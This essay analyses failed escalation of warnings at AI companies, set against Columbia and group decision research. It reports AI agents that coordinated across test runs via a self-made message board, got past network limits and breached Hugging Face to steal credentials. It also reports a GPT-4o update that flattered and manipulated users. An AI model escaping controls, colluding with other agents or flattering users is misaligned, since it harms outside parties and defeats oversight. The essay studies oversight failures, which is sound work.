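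The late May observation came about six weeks before the agents first extracted Hugging Face's credentials, on July 11. OpenAI doesn't say which team made the observation or whom, if anyone, it told, so the case is hard to classify. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, which would be failed escalation. It may also have told nobody, either because it chose to keep silent or because it didn't think the behaviour was important.

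The on-call responders on June 27 came closer to the truth when they traced the alert to its source within the company and recognised that agents were using the message board. The alert was about hacking and came during a hacking test, an obvious innocent explanation that may have reassured them. OpenAI does not give their reasons or say who else heard their advice. The responders do not seem to have known that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. The agents kept using that access until the service broke down on July 4.

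People with authority did learn of the break-in itself on July 5, and they quickly handled it as a security problem. Staff took the service offline that day, and OpenAI reported a flaw in the software to its developer on July 6. According to OpenAI, however, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier.

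The missing fact mattered because fixing the software flaw would solve the problem only if the flaw was its sole cause. If the agents had been looking for ways out since May and sharing what they found, they would probably look for another. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. The rebuild had also wiped the message board as a side effect, but the agents soon made a new one.

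A leader would have had good reason to delay the restart if they had known what the May team, the June responders and the July responders had each seen. OpenAI does not report that anyone knew all of it.

For about a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached another company, Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. In its first public account, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fits the alert of July 19, but that alert came six days after the main attack ended. OpenAI staff connected the incident to the company's own agents on July 20, when they found stolen Hugging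 Face credentials and compared findings with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's safety review committees appear only later in this history. Fortune (2026) reported a July 24 statement that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI says the investigation and planned repairs went through its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI does not say whether either body heard about the message board before July 20.

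The SAG's scope may be part of the explanation. Its regular work centres on capability thresholds and deployments, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and only a small number of staff used. So staff may not have been writing a Capabilities Report in which to mention the agents' behaviour.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June warnings as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, but it takes its facts from the technical report. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research covered only July 7 to 13, so it did not check the earlier decisions. OpenAI has an incentive to make its staff look blameless, so its admissions about May and June are fairly credible. But it left out what happened to the May observation, and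 a reader can't tell whether that was because it was embarrassing or because nobody could reconstruct it.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI accepted that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It also acknowledged the problem of categories: agents can behave in new ways that don't fit neatly into traditional safety or security incidents. In response, the company is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended, to its existing plan for safety incidents. The technical report describes four parts:

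- Levels of severity, with rules for which behaviours staff must escalate. Examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs.
- A procedure for sorting and escalating what automated monitors or employees notice.
- A clearer list of the teams that must take part in a response.
- Rules on who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

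Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI listed it under "Changes made", but wrote that the company "is developing" the severity levels and described the rest as things the protocol "will" do.

OpenAI has software that reads the reasoning its models write as they work, and has already connected it to a system that alerts staff. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

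In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on a Hugging Face server to high-level control of several groups of machines. Acting within an hour would have been fast enough, at least if the first alert came early.

The pause rule also changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless someone can show that the alert is false. The June responders could hardly have shown this, because they had confirmed that the agents' behaviour was real. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had put that behaviour in the most severe class, and it has not published the boundaries between classes.

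OpenAI commits to less when an engineer notices a problem than when a monitor does. It promises to escalate employees' observations "appropriately" but sets no deadline, and its description of the protocol doesn't require anyone to inform the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A response team could therefore handle an incident well while the committee deciding on the next model remains unaware of it.

There is little evidence that the changes work. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have detected the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had already used the investigation's findings to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so this result doesn't show how the monitor would handle something new.

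The result also concerns detection, which worked in June, when a security tool raised the alarm and people investigated. To learn whether escalation has improved, OpenAI would need to measure how long a real warning takes to reach someone who can stop a run, and how often it arrives with the important details intact. It could run drills by giving an engineer a realistic but invented observation, telling no one else, and checking whether the SAG hears about it and in what form. Neither of OpenAI's August accounts reports a drill or figures of this kind.

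Frequent false alerts could also undermine the pause rule. Staff who repeatedly have to pause expensive training for harmless behaviour will be under pressure to find a reason, within half an hour, to call the next alert false. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing the number of severe alerts, pauses and false positives, or at least giving these figures to the SAG.

### The Columbia foam strike

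The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is much better documented, because independent investigators obtained the emails, logs and meeting transcripts. On January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to NASA (2013). Later tests and data indicated that the foam had broken through the wing's leading edge. On February 1, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot air entered the wing and destroyed it, the news site Spaceflight Now reported. All seven astronauts died.

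The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers saw the strike on the shuttle's wing on film the day after launch and emailed a report and video clips throughout NASA and its contractors. None of the cameras had captured the impact clearly, so the head of the group reviewing the film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit, which would require help from the military.

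Over the weekend, Boeing engineers estimated the damage using a model that NASA and its contractors had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. The man who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

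The engineers made a separate calculation for the panels on the wing's leading edge, which indicated that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one of the paths they considered, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would survive, because foam is less dense than the ice used in the original tests. The board concluded that the assumptions and uncertainty in this work were never fully presented to the managers running the mission. This is a clear case of uncertainty absorption, partly by the engineers themselves.

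The Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during the flight, discussed the strike on January 21. It first dealt with other matters, including the shuttle's landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. A manager then reported that engineers were studying the possible damage and options for responding to it. The chair, Linda Ham, doubted that the strike mattered for the current mission, since there was "not much we can do about it". She asked instead about NASA's reasons for flying again after earlier foam losses. A flaw in those reasons could have delayed the next mission, which she was due to help manage.

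That afternoon, the engineers analysing the strike, known as the Debris Assessment Team, agreed that they needed pictures. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote in the request that without better images the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". The mission managers did not know the engineers were this uncertain, but Rocha sent the request to his superiors in the engineering department. The team had avoided the usual mission chain largely because the mission's managers had taken little part in its work. Because the request came through engineering, shuttle managers saw it as something engineers would like rather than an operational need.

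Two other requests had gone through informal channels. A contractor's manager had asked Lambert Austin, a senior NASA manager, what it would take to get images, and both Austin and Hale had contacted the military. On January 22, Austin told Ham, who asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for images. They said they had not requested any and knew of no official request. NASA then cancelled the military's preparations, about 90 minutes after Hale's call had started them.

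Ham never directly asked the Debris Assessment Team whether it wanted the pictures. The engineers took the cancellation as a final refusal. Unlike the engineers who opposed the launch of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, they had not argued their case directly with the managers who made the decision.

The team's status helps explain why. Under NASA's procedures, a group formed to study such an unusual event should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and managers responsible for it. This one never did, which left it in what the board called "organizational limbo". Its engineers had the right expertise, but no senior manager had a clear duty to listen to them. The search for a "requirement" made things worse, because a serious technical doubt had little influence until someone turned it into an official request.

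NASA's safety staff did not get the missing facts to the people making the decisions. One safety official had heard that the foam strike on Columbia was "in-family", NASA's term for an event within past experience. NASA's most senior safety official said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in a later chapter of its report, *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), that shuttle safety staff had failed to assess anomalies adequately and had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

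Still, Ham did receive one plain warning. After the cancellation, she asked whether NASA could say that lost foam would never endanger the shuttle. Austin replied "NO" that afternoon and listed the leading-edge panels among the most critical areas. Ham could have reconsidered getting images at that point, but the written warning did not change the decision. Better escalation alone might therefore not have been enough.

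Columbia is a useful comparison for AI companies because it shows how a group can lose track of a fact even while many of its members are discussing it. The cases differ in one important way: Rocha's team made a specific request, which NASA's managers cancelled, whereas OpenAI has not reported that its May team asked anyone to do anything. A rule that protects requests would have helped at NASA, but OpenAI also needs a way to notice observations that arrive without a request.

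### GPT-4 tests in India

A committee can review only what people submit to it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release, but according to several accounts, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the test. It also reports that in winter 2022 he told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

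A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz brought the episode back into the news in April 2026, and Semafor covered it in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Drawing on the investigation, the Indian outlet Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

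Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the tests in India did not use GPT-4. After the New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine there. The denial was therefore wrong, and the central claim that the test took place is now well supported.

What OpenAI's leaders knew is less certain. Madhyamam reports that nobody told them about the test at the time, yet both accounts fault Altman for not telling the board about it. He could have withheld it only if he knew. Perhaps he learned of it between the test and the board meeting, but the accounts do not establish this. They also rely on what insiders told journalists. The joint board's minutes or its members' sworn testimony would be better evidence of whether Microsoft asked for approval and what answer it got.

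If Microsoft knew that it needed approval and went ahead without it, the main problem was that it broke a rule. A director then learned about the bypassed safety review through an informal conversation, which is better described as failed escalation. The joint board depended on two companies to bring it their plans, and apparently had no reliable way to find out when one of them did not. An AI company's internal committee has the same weakness if it relies on product teams to tell it about upcoming launches. It could instead require a technical control that prevents engineers from releasing a new model to users without its approval.

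### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

People who know how events ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Anyone reading about June 27 already knows about the attack in July, so the decision to let the test continue looks careless. At the time, the responders saw one alert among an unknown number of others. Spaceflight Now similarly noted that Ham's critics had the benefit of hindsight.

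OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether the early signals should have prompted it to act sooner. The OpenAI technical report says that, with hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the article published that day, OpenAI wrote "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI accepts that staff made a mistake, while "could have" might only mean that an earlier response was possible.

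To judge the decision fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts came to nothing. Suppose that between May and July, OpenAI staff noticed agents breaking some rule 300 times, and that three of those observations were early signs of the attack. Stopping the test every time would have caused 297 false alarms. Suppose also that only six of the 300 cases involved agents both cooperating across separate tests and getting past a network restriction, and that the three early signs were among those six. Stopping only for that combination would have caused three false alarms. The June decision looks reasonable unless the responders could see that their alert was one of the six, in which case it looks poor.

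OpenAI has not published a record that would settle this. The record would need to cover informal observations as well as automatic alerts, and show for each one what staff knew at the time, what they decided and what happened afterwards, without details that investigators added later. The company could then mix the June case with harmless ones and give the files to experienced responders elsewhere who did not know the outcomes. If most of the responders would have stopped the June test but let most of the harmless ones continue, the argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight would be weak.

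OpenAI already has some of the data needed for a fair test. Its investigators went back over millions of past runs to study how often and how badly agents misbehaved. Those runs could show how common the behaviour was, but the test would also require evidence of what people had noticed, which is probably scattered across incident tickets and chat messages.

Even without the record, the objection is stronger against some criticisms than others. Stopping an important test is expensive, and the responders may have had good reasons to let it run. But telling the leaders of the July 5 response about the message board would have taken only a few minutes. The criticism that they weren't told doesn't depend on later discoveries, since on-call staff had identified the message board in June. At NASA, the engineers asked for pictures while the shuttle was still in orbit. Ham and other managers doubted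 that the images would be sharp enough, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

A record of harmless alerts can also mislead. Ham said NASA's case for flying after a previous foam loss relied partly on 112 flights without dangerous damage, and she called the reasoning "lousy". She was right to doubt it, because even with a 2.6% chance of disaster on each flight, NASA would have had about a one in 20 chance of completing 112 flights safely.

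Very few of those flights resembled Columbia's. One NASA engineer recalled that foam as large as this piece had hit a shuttle only "two or three times". Three harmless strikes are very weak evidence of safety, because even if each large strike had a 63% chance of destroying the shuttle, all three would still end safely about one time in 20. An AI company that counts its harmless alerts as evidence of safety could make the same mistake if most of them came from weaker models, or from agents that had not yet learned to work together.

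## Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Even when someone reports a fact and it reaches a member of the safety review committee, that member still has to bring it up. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this step by giving some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member, then seeing which facts the group uses. The groups mostly talk about what all their members knew beforehand and leave out much of what only one member knew. The participants were students, online volunteers, doctors and board members of non-profits.

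### Four facts against six

Imagine three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have to decide whether to release a model. All three have read a report with four reassuring facts: the model scored below the danger threshold on a biology test and a hacking test, outside testers found nothing serious, and the safeguards held up in a trial. Each reviewer also knows two worrying facts, learned from colleagues, that the other two don't know.

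| Reviewer | Worrying facts that only this reviewer knows |
|---|---|
| Ana | The hacking test crashed on a fifth of its tasks. The model scores much higher with better tools. |
| Ben | Two people got past the safeguards with the same trick. The filters are weak in several languages. |
| Chloe | The model behaved oddly in an unrelated coding test. Monitoring software missed some of its activity. |

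If all ten facts matter equally, all three reviewers arrive ready to approve the release, because each knows the same four facts in favour and only two against. Between them, however, they know six facts against. This is a hidden profile, a distribution of facts in which each member's own facts favour the wrong option and only the combined facts show the right one.

A vote would not help, because all three reviewers would vote for release. Each has drawn a sensible conclusion from what they know, and nobody has lied or kept quiet out of fear. The group can get the answer right only if its members share evidence against the conclusion they have all reached.

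Unshared information (facts that only one member holds) doesn't always create a hidden profile. If the report had included four of the six worrying facts, no reviewer would have started with more facts for release than against it, and the group could have reached the right decision even with a poor discussion.

### The student president experiment

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the hidden profile in an experiment with 228 students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four had to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, and A was the best candidate in the sense that he had the most qualities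 they valued.

In 18 groups, every member read all the facts. In the other groups, each member read only some of the facts, but the group together had all of them. Each of these members saw two of A's eight good points and all four of his bad ones. In some of these groups, the facts also made B look good to every member. In others, they made B look good to half the members and C look good to the other half, because Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to produce a more thorough discussion.

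When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose candidate A. When the facts were split among members, only 18% of 38 groups did, fewer than the one-third expected from choosing at random among the three candidates. Disagreement between supporters of B and C didn't help groups choose A.

Discussion made students' preferences slightly worse where everyone had the flattering picture of B, with support for B rising from 61% to 75%. Stasser and Titus had warned all the participants that other members might have facts they lacked, so a general warning was not enough to prevent this.

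The students wrote down what they remembered about the candidates before and after talking. Afterwards they remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, rather than more of his bad points, each of which usually only one member had read. If the discussion had spread the unshared facts, they should have remembered more of the bad points. This is indirect evidence, because it measures what people remembered and not what they said.

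Members' starting preferences mattered a great deal. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups began with three members favouring one candidate and one favouring another, and 24 of them chose the majority's candidate. Only seven groups chose A when the facts were split among the members, and each had at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

### How the number of holders affects what gets mentioned

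Stasser and Titus gave two explanations. People tend to recall and argue for facts that support what they already prefer. Even without this tendency, a fact that several people know has more chances to come up than a fact that only one person knows.

If n members hold a fact, and each of them mentions it with probability p, the chance that the group hears it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that no one who holds the fact mentions it. In a committee of six with p = 0.3, a fact comes up with probability 0.30 if one member holds it, 0.51 if two do, and 0.88 if all six do. A fact that everyone holds is therefore almost three times as likely to come up as a fact that only one member holds, even though each member is equally likely to mention any fact they hold.

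In the release example, three reviewers know each reassuring fact, so with the same p the probability that it is mentioned is 0.66. On average, the reviewers mention 2.6 of the four reassuring facts and 1.8 of the six worrying ones. Ana then leaves the meeting knowing all four reassuring facts and an average of 3.2 worrying ones, made up of her own two and 1.2 of her colleagues' four. That balance still favours release. She would know more facts against release than for it only if she heard at least three of her colleagues' four worrying facts, and the chance of that is about 8%.

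A value of 0.3 is plausible. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), three-person groups did a similar task, picking the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each of six facts about the best candidate was known to only one member. The 46 groups that worked without help mentioned an average of 1.7 of these facts (28%), and 15 of the groups chose the right candidate. The participants were strangers typing in an online chat, though, so p could be quite different in a boardroom.

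The formula assumes that p is the same for every member and every fact, but p is probably lower in some cases and higher in others. If the reviewers mention reassuring facts with probability 0.3 but worrying ones with only 0.2, because the worrying ones go against their view, the average number of worrying facts they mention drops from 1.8 to 1.2. On the other hand, Chloe might guess that nobody else has heard about the coding test and make a point of mentioning it, which would raise p for the facts the group is missing.

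The formula also assumes that members decide independently whether to mention a fact. If the chair rules a topic out of order, six members who know about it are no more likely to get it discussed than one. If all six assume that someone else will mention a well-known problem, the chance that it comes up could be far below 0.88. In both cases the formula exaggerates the advantage of shared facts.

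Finally, p may depend on the size of the committee. Suppose a company doubles a committee from three members to six but keeps the meeting at one hour, so each member has half as long to speak and p falls from 0.3 to 0.15. A fact that everyone knows comes up almost as often as before (0.62 instead of 0.66), but a fact that only one member knows comes up half as often. Adding members therefore brings in more unshared facts but leaves less time to discuss each one.

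There may also be a social reason. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman (1999), in *Mutual Enhancement*, found that people think better of each other when they talk about things they both know. A reviewer who brings up the biology score gets nods from colleagues who have read the same page, while one who brings up a story about missing logs has to explain where it came from and why it matters. The sampling formula leaves out this social pressure, which could lead a cautious member to raise fewer unshared facts even when there is plenty of time.

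### What later experiments found

Researchers have repeated the basic experiment many times. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of information sharing, with 4,795 groups. In 23 of those studies, covering 901 groups, they could compare how much of the discussion went to shared and to unshared facts. Expressed as a correlation and corrected for measurement error, the difference was 0.69, a large bias toward shared facts. Zero would mean that groups gave both kinds equal time.

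It was larger still, at 0.86, for judgment tasks, where no answer could be proved correct, compared with 0.62 for tasks with a provable answer. Only four studies used judgment tasks, so the gap is uncertain. But a release decision is mostly a judgment, and a committee usually cannot prove to a doubting member that a model is too dangerous.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) covers 65 studies of hidden profiles, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

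Groups that discuss more unshared information tend to make better decisions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.50 between a group's performance and how much unshared information it discussed, compared with 0.32 for how openly its members communicated in general. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. So a meeting in which everyone talks freely about the report may do little good if nobody brings up information the others lack.

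A moderate increase in sharing may not be enough. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran 281 online groups of five and found ways to get more facts into the discussion, but the decisions did not improve significantly. The release example suggests one reason. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.4, Ana hears 1.6 of her colleagues' worrying facts on average instead of 1.2. The worrying facts she knows then rise from 3.2 to 3.6, still fewer than the 4 that favor release, so she would still vote for release. On average, the worrying facts outnumber the others only when p passes 0.5. Another possible reason is that people discount facts that go against their preference even after hearing them, as Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found.

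Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups shared more information when their members resembled each other (a correlation of 0.22) and when more of the members could have found the answer alone (0.52). The groups with the most to gain from sharing therefore tended to share the least. Companies usually fill a review committee with different kinds of experts so that it will have more information to draw on, but those differences may make its members less inclined to share it.

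### Doctors diagnosing patients

The studies that most resemble professional review involved doctors. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) formed teams that each had a resident (a doctor in specialist training), an intern and a medical student. Each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some details of the case appeared in all three versions and others in only one. The team then met to agree on a diagnosis.

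Like the students, the doctors were more likely to discuss details that everyone had seen, and they raised those details earlier. The order matters because a chair who ends the discussion as soon as the group seems to agree will mostly cut off facts that only one person knows. As discussions went on, the residents, who led the teams, increasingly repeated unshared details that someone had already mentioned, which kept those details from being forgotten. In a later report on teams of this kind, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) found more wrong diagnoses when the crucial details were unshared.

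These teams had relevant training, a clear hierarchy and a task much like their daily work, as does a safety review committee. But the patients were invented, so a wrong diagnosis would harm nobody, and a team treating a real patient could have gone back with another question.

### Decisive facts and weak facts

The experiments apply less well to risks that a single fact can reveal. If a tester has watched the model produce working instructions for a nerve agent, the other members' reassuring test scores hardly matter. The committee only needs to hear that fact, and someone who knows its importance will probably mention it.

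Other risks become visible only when a group puts several weak facts together. In the release example, each of the six worrying facts has an innocent explanation, and none would stop a release by itself. The committee has to hear most of them to see the risk, which is much harder than hearing one decisive fact. If p is 0.3, the group hears a single decisive fact 30% of the time, while Ana hears at least three of her colleagues' four worrying facts only 8% of the time. Raising p to 0.6 doubles the first chance but multiplies the second by almost six, to 48%. A company that improves its meetings should therefore expect the largest gains in detecting risks that no single member can see.

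Most of the experiments concern facts that are weak individually. Stasser and Titus, like Córdova and colleagues, defined the best option by counting points, so no single fact could settle the question. Their results are therefore poor evidence that a committee would overlook the nerve agent. When one member knows a decisive fact about a danger, 18% is far too low an estimate of the chance that the group notices it, at least if that member is in the room and recognises the fact's importance.

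Counting also misses facts that matter only in combination. One reviewer might know that a network filter was off on Tuesday night, and another that the model's logs have a gap that night. Neither fact is worrying alone, so neither reviewer has a reason to raise it, and p could be close to zero. The agents' message board and the July break-in at OpenAI were also more significant together than apart, although the failure there was in escalation, not in a meeting. Detective tasks, in which groups combine clues to identify a culprit, probably resemble this situation more than tasks about job candidates do.

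### Whether the results are too artificial

These findings might seem to apply only to undergraduates. The typical group consists of strangers who have never worked together and will never meet again. They have perhaps half an hour, often without notes, to make a decision that affects nobody. Most importantly, the researcher has arranged the facts to mislead them.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden profile to 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Groups of three, with the facts split among their members, chose a manager from three candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other two each had four good and six bad. Eight other board members who saw all the facts each picked the best candidate, but only eight of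 the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) did.

The board members did about as badly as the students had in 1985. They were fairly confident in their choices and satisfied with how they had reached them, but neither confidence nor satisfaction was significantly related to being right. Groups that started with a majority for one candidate were more confident than the others, and 29 of those 35 groups chose the majority's candidate. A committee chair therefore cannot rely on members' satisfaction with a meeting as a sign that the important facts came out.

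But Coffeng and colleagues kept some of the artificial conditions. The board members had ten minutes to memorise their information sheets, couldn't take notes, and had to give the sheets back before a discussion of at most fifteen minutes. Nobody told them that their colleagues had different facts. The study therefore responds well to the complaint about using students but does little to address the complaint about short meetings.

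Studies that use strangers may well exaggerate the problem. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the suspect in a crime. When all members had the same evidence, groups of strangers did best. When each member had unique clues, the groups that did best contained at least two people who knew each other. These familiar groups pooled their clues, while the strangers tended to add up their individual opinions. A committee whose members have worked together for a year is more like the familiar groups. However, Coffeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups whose members knew each other better shared less, so familiarity is not a dependable remedy.

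Typing in a chat probably does not explain the results. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles* found no effect of the medium on how much unshared information groups pooled. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation Of Virtuality And Information Sharing In Teams*, which covers 94 studies, found that working at a distance improved the sharing of unique information but made communication less open overall.

The complaint that researchers arrange the facts to mislead is harder to answer. Stasser and Titus chose the distribution of facts that would mislead a group most if its members failed to pool what they knew, and their 18% success rate applies only to these hidden profiles. Nobody seems to have measured how often hidden profiles occur in practice. If one release decision in 20 involved a hidden profile, and the committee solved a fifth of those, hidden profiles would lead it to the wrong answer in 4%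 of its release decisions. If one in 200 did, the figure would be 0.4%.

AI companies may produce hidden profiles without anyone arranging them. A company sends the results of its planned tests to the whole committee, but odd observations tend to be known only to whoever made them. A hidden profile arises when the planned tests are reassuring and the odd observations are not, as in the release example. If the planned tests are alarming, every member already sees the danger. Hidden profiles should therefore be most common for models that have just passed their official tests, when a committee has the least reason to look further. This argument is based on how paperwork flows, and no one has checked it against actual committee files.

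### How an AI company's committee would differ

Several features of a real committee should weaken the effect. Members can keep the documents in front of them, so they don't depend on memory as the board members did. They can also meet more than once. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive" when it is unsure, whereas the groups in the experiments had to choose using the information they had. A member from the cybersecurity team presumably expects to speak for that team, and so has a reason to raise facts that nobody else knows.

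The standard for a decision also matters, perhaps more than any of these. Ana favoured release because she weighed four facts against two. Under a cautious rule, two unexplained worries might be enough to delay a release regardless of test scores. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then each have arrived opposed to release, and there would have been no hidden profile to solve. OpenAI sometimes applies roughly this kind of rule, treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out, and this also leads to false alarms.

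Other features of a safety review committee should make the effect stronger. A committee has far more to read than 16 facts about a candidate, so each fact gets less time. If most members expect to approve a release, because the company has announced a date or because the last five models were fine, the meeting begins with the kind of majority that usually won in the experiments. Disagreement at the start may help, but a committee shouldn't count on it. In a study of 135 groups, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever discovered the right answer, and that groups whose members disagreed at the start did better. Stasser and Titus had looked for the same benefit and not found it. In the Dutch study, all seven groups in which each member preferred a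 different candidate chose wrongly.

Security rules that limit each team to the information it needs for its own work probably make this problem worse. They leave more facts known to only one person, and under the sampling formula, a fact is less likely to come up when fewer people know it.

The experiments are too optimistic in one important way: the researchers made sure that at least one member of every group knew each fact. If no member knows a fact, n is zero and the formula gives it no chance of being mentioned, however good the discussion is. Even when an engineer's observation does reach the committee, usually only one member knows about it, and that member heard it second-hand and may not be able to answer even the first question about it.

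## Facts that reach the decision but are given too little weight

Decision-makers discount a fact when they hear it but treat it as weaker evidence than it is. For example, an engineer may report a fact and a manager may pass it on to the committee, which may hear it in the meeting and still approve the release as if it had not.

A committee that goes ahead despite a warning has not necessarily discounted it. Let p be the chance that a model has a defect, H the harm from releasing it with the defect, and D the cost of a delay long enough to find and fix the problem. The delay is worthwhile when

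p × H > D.

When p = 0.3 and D = 1, the right decision depends on H. If the defect only makes the model's jokes worse, H might be 2, and the committee should release the model because pH is 0.6, which is less than D. If the defect harms vulnerable users, H might be 10, and the committee should wait because pH is 3. A committee that accepts the 0.3 and releases the model with bad jokes has weighed the warning properly, while one that releases the harmful model after persuading itself that p is only 0.05 has discounted the warning. An outsider who sees only that both committees released their models cannot tell which of them discounted the warning.

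### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case of this kind. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published eight days later, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health.

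OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Evidence | What it showed | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, chat and personality | Generally good results | Probably not, since none tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Probably not, since users often like agreeable answers |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off | Yes, but nobody named the problem |

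OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of its testers' "subjective flags." It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI now says launching was the wrong call and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

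The post-mortem doesn't name the people who made the decision or mention the Safety Advisory Group, whose framework covers only severe harm. It is therefore evidence about how OpenAI weighed a warning in an ordinary launch review, and only indirectly about its safety review committee.

Part of the failure was how the testers described what they had noticed. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. A report that the model seemed "slightly off" could mean that it used too many exclamation marks or that it would praise a user's dangerous plan. If a tester had written that the model agreed with him even when he was wrong, and attached three conversations, somebody could have checked the claim in an afternoon.

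People who receive a vague warning can ask what it means, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone did. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, and one of them might have recognised what the testers were describing. In its post-mortem, OpenAI presents the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have spent a few more days finding out what was bothering the testers.

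OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even based on impressions it cannot measure, and even when user trials look good. The new tests are the easiest of these promises to keep, but they cover a defect that OpenAI already knows about. Acting on impressions could catch new defects, but OpenAI does not explain how strong an impression has to be to block a launch, and it might never launch anything if every slight misgiving were enough.

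### What the testers' warning was worth

Bayes' rule gives how much weight a warning deserves. The odds of a defect after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is if the defect exists than if it doesn't.

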